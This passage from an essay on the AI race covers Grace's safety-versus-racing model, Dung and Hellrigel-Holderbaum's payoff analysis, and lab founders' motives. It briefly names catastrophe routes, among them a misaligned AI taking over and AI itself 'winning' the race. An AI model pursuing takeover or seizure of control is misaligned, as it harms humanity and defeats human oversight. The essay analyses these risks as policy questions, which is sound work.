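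Grace also considered a lab that can't stop its rival. In one example, the rival puts all its effort into speed, and unaligned AI has a 7 per cent chance of causing disaster. Half of any safety work the first lab does also benefits the rival. A lab that works only on safety gives up its chance of winning, but in her model this is still its best choice, because making the likely winner halfway safe is worth more than a chance of winning without safety. If a lab only wants a good outcome, it may do better as a research institute than as a competitor. Grace doesn't put much faith in the model, and the result depends on the rival using the research.

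In the essay, Grace also answered Steven Byrnes, who thought that trying to slow AI down through regulation would fail and make AI researchers see safety researchers as enemies. She replied that most AI researchers don't want to destroy the world either, and that people outside the safety community could do the campaigning. On China, she argued that if only fear of China kept America from slowing down, China could propose that both slow down, and America would agree. In *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity* (2023), she added that the winner of an AI race might be the AI itself.

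### Why winning may not end the danger

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue against racing to build advanced AI, and their argument doesn't depend on there being only one critical try at alignment. They list several ways advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. A misaligned AI might take over, or people might use an aligned one to seize power. A country might start a war to stop a rival from getting AGI. Successive disruptions might cause society to break down, or people might gradually hand control to AI because competition rewards them for it. Solving alignment would directly remove only the danger of a misaligned AI taking over.

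They also argue that these risks "are not one-shot". Even if the first AGI is safe enough, a later one may not be, so a careful winner would still have to deal with the systems that followed. A lead also may not bring decisive power. An AI thirty steps ahead of today's might be able to defeat a rival fifteen steps ahead, but not one twenty-nine steps ahead.

For these reasons, they lower the payoff in their model for racing alone from 4 to 3, and the payoff when both sides race from 2 to 1. Mutual restraint is still worth 3, and holding back while the other side races is worth 0. Racing is therefore still never worse than holding back, whatever the other side does, so the case against it depends on their further claim that a country's restraint makes its rival less likely to race. If the rival is certain to race when you do, holding back is better as long as it reduces the chance of the rival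 racing to less than two-thirds.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't say what to do about a rival that will race no matter what, because they think no such rival exists. Many people at the labs believe they face several such rivals. Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude is a discouraging example of restraint, since OpenAI hurried anyway. But restraint can hardly reassure a rival that has heard only rumours of a new product, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum want agreements that each side can check and enforce.

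Defenders of the labs can accept much of this and still argue, as a reader of Astral Codex Ten suggested, that if a headlong rush to AGI is going to happen, at least one lab that cares about alignment should be in it. This is a reasonable argument for one such lab, but a much weaker one for a second or third, whose founders also have to show why they couldn't do as much good by joining the first. They usually answer that they don't trust it, and they may be right, but this distrust also makes the careful labs race each other.

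Another defence is that without DeepMind and OpenAI, the field would be led by companies that had never thought about extinction. That would be worse in some ways, since those companies might have published no risk policies and hired few alignment researchers. But if they had started several years later, other people would have had those years to prepare, and nobody knows how to weigh that extra time against the weaker safety efforts. The case that the labs raised the overall risk is stronger for someone who thinks alignment is hard and needs time than for someone who thinks it mostly requires the leading developer to make a serious effort.

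### Profit, ambition and the belief that someone will build it

If nobody had held the one-shot belief, Google would still have declared a code red, because ChatGPT threatened its search business. OpenAI would still have wanted to launch a chatbot before Anthropic did. Meta would still have hired OpenAI's researchers, since Mark Zuckerberg shows no sign of having entered the race out of fear of a single irreparable failure. Commercial competition can explain nearly all of the acceleration in the years since 2022, when most of the money arrived.

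Before then, the belief that alignment allows only one try could have had more influence. It was part of the reason Yudkowsky's institute existed, and Hassabis met Thiel through that institute. But both men would have wanted AGI whether or not anyone held that belief. OpenAI's founders acted mainly out of distrust of Google and DeepMind, and Anthropic's founders planned mostly for a world in which they could learn from mistakes.

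These motives also coexist in the same people. Hassabis has said he likes nothing better than a commercial battle, yet Fortune reports that scientific discovery motivates him more. He has a "gnawing feeling" that getting AGI "safely over the line" is much more important than the commercial race. A person with all these motives may not know which one led him to build AI, and he doesn't have to decide.

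The belief that somebody will build AGI anyway has probably done more than the one-shot belief to make people who fear AGI compete to build it. Altman began his first email to Musk with it, and Anthropic still calls its strategy a bet that powerful AI is coming regardless. A founder who stopped believing that failure is final could still argue that a careful developer should lead, because even a repairable disaster is worth avoiding. But if he stopped believing that AI is inevitable, he would have to explain why he is building something he fears when he could help to delay it.
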